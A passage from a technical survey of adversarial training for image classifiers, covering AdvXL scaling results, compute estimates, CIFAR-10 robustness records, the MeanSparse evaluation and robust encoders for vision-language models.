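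Pre-training with one attack step gave the same final robustness as with three, using half the compute. Fine-tuning was essential, because without it the network's robustness was only 39.3%. Using one attack step instead of three during fine-tuning lowered robustness by only 1.9 points.

Photographs from the web come with captions instead of class labels. To use them, Wang and colleagues took a text encoder of the CLIP type, which turns a caption into a list of numbers, and kept its weights fixed. They trained the image encoder to place each attacked photograph close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. If h_i is the encoding of image i, t_j that of caption j, and τ a learned constant, half of the loss for image i is

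$$-\frac12\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(h_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

and the other half compares caption i with all the images. The attacker changes only the photograph, to raise this loss.

The table shows percentage accuracy for ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, in order of increasing network size. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are web collections of about 400 million and 1.3 billion images.

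| Network | Largest dataset | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, longer | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, longer | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
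| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than triples the compute and adds 0.2 points of robustness, compared with 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K. Larger networks evidently need more data to justify the extra compute, which is consistent with the advice from CIFAR-10 to increase network size and data together. More varied data helps even when the network sees the same number of images, but only by 1.4 points for ViT-L. Most of the later gains come from changing several things at once.

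Scale can also change which architecture is more robust. With the same two-stage recipe on ImageNet, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points under PGD-20. With LAION-400M and larger versions of both, the transformer was 3.7 points ahead. The advantage of a denoising block, or any other layer, at one scale may therefore disappear at another.

The largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. It was trained on 5.12 billion images at 84×84, then 38.4 million at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% under AutoAttack for the previous best, a Swin-L. ViT-g/14 was also more robust than earlier networks to attacks bounded in other norms, although it was trained only against L-infinity attacks.

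Wang and colleagues count 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations for this run, about 12 times as many as for the Swin-L run. Without small images and short attacks, it would have taken about 250 times as many.

The 2018 run of Xie and colleagues fits roughly into the same count. A ResNet-152 needs about 11.3 billion multiplications for one forward pass, and each image went through 30 attack steps and a weight update:

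$$110 \times 1.28\times10^{6} \times 31 \times 11.3\times10^{9} \approx 4.9\times10^{19}$$

This is almost as much as the Swin-L run and about a thirteenth of the ViT-g run. The big difference is that Xie and colleagues showed the network 141 million images and attacked each for 30 steps, while the AdvXL run used 36 times as many images with two or three steps each. Their robust accuracies are not comparable, since the 2018 test used random targets at 16/255.

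(The count in Wang and colleagues appears to leave out the cost of backward passes and additions. With those included, the ViT-g run took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, only about twice as many as the CIFAR-10 record.)

### Where the records stand

The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 using selected RobustBench entries as of April 2026. The years refer to first release, and accuracies are measured under the strongest known attack at ε = 8/255.

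| Year | Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 53.08 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real, unlabelled | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 65.87 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71 |

Much of this rise comes from extra training data. A WideResNet-70-16 from the same paper as the 2020 entry, trained without extra images, reached only 57.14%. A much smaller ResNet-18 variant reached 58.50% after training with 100 million synthetic images.

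The second-place entry on the leaderboard uses MeanSparse, a filter that is added to a network after adversarial training and removes small variations of each feature around its average. Adding it to the record network seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that computes gradients as if the filter were absent reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network without it. On another network, accuracy was 71.07% without the filter and 68.94% with it. In both cases the apparent gain came from obstructing the attack. Unlike MeanSparse, the 2018 block is part of the network during training and has usable gradients, but these results are a reason not to judge any filter by AutoAttack alone.

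The leaderboard's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so it no longer shows the best published result. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large transformer reaches 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 1.3 points higher than the record WideResNet's, a difference just beyond sampling error.

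Their experiments also show how much transformers depend on data. A smaller transformer had 56.9% accuracy under PGD-40 after training on the original images alone, and 73.6% after training on synthetic images alone. A mixture with 90% synthetic images did best, at 73.8%. Longer training also helped, raising the large transformer's accuracy from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000.

*Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether synthetic training images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. If they do, part of the progress since 2021 would not carry over to new photographs.

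*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, presumably at the usual 4/255. This is half a point above the AdvXL network, too small a gap to show a real difference if the test used the usual 5,000 images. The paper also describes oscillations in the training loss that led to overfitting.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

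A vision-language model passes an image through an encoder and gives the result to a language model. An attacker who can alter the image can try to steer the model's text output, and a robust encoder should make this harder. AdvXL is well suited to producing such encoders because it trains them to match the text encodings of CLIP-type models.

Wang and colleagues hope that adversarially trained networks will come to rival CLIP and the vision-language model Flamingo. But their tests cover only ImageNet classification, where the attacker has to change one label. A language model can go wrong in many more ways, so 71% on ImageNet is weak evidence of how well the whole system would resist an attack.

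Adjusting the text input takes less compute. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a method intended to make an existing vision-language model more robust by learning a single prompt word.

The human study offers limited evidence about an undefended model, GPT-4, which labelled 44% of the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 64% for people. The attack targeted a different network, so some of its effect may have transferred to GPT-4, but it is hard to say how much without GPT-4's accuracy on the clean images.

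### Scaling without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also find that robustness grows with scale, but they tested attacks that neither use the models' gradients nor limit the size of the change. They compared 36 existing image models, including ResNets, CLIP models and self-supervised models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks were random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulated objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style.

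They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six kinds of attack, the fit to the number of training images D is

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Over the whole range of datasets, this is a fall from about 36% to 23%. In a separate fit, ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 13.4 points. The two effects cannot be added together, because larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so each fit includes part of the other's effect.

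Individual models also lie far from the line. The best, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, while the formula gives about 30% for its dataset. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of its training images, but the 36 models differ in many ways, so comparing finished models cannot isolate one cause.

These results do not predict robustness to PGD. An ordinary ResNet-50 can correctly classify many altered photographs, but in tests by Shafahi and colleagues its accuracy was only 0.1% under PGD-50 at ε = 2/255. Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on altered images. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly, although adversarial training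 does help on average over all the corruptions in that test set.
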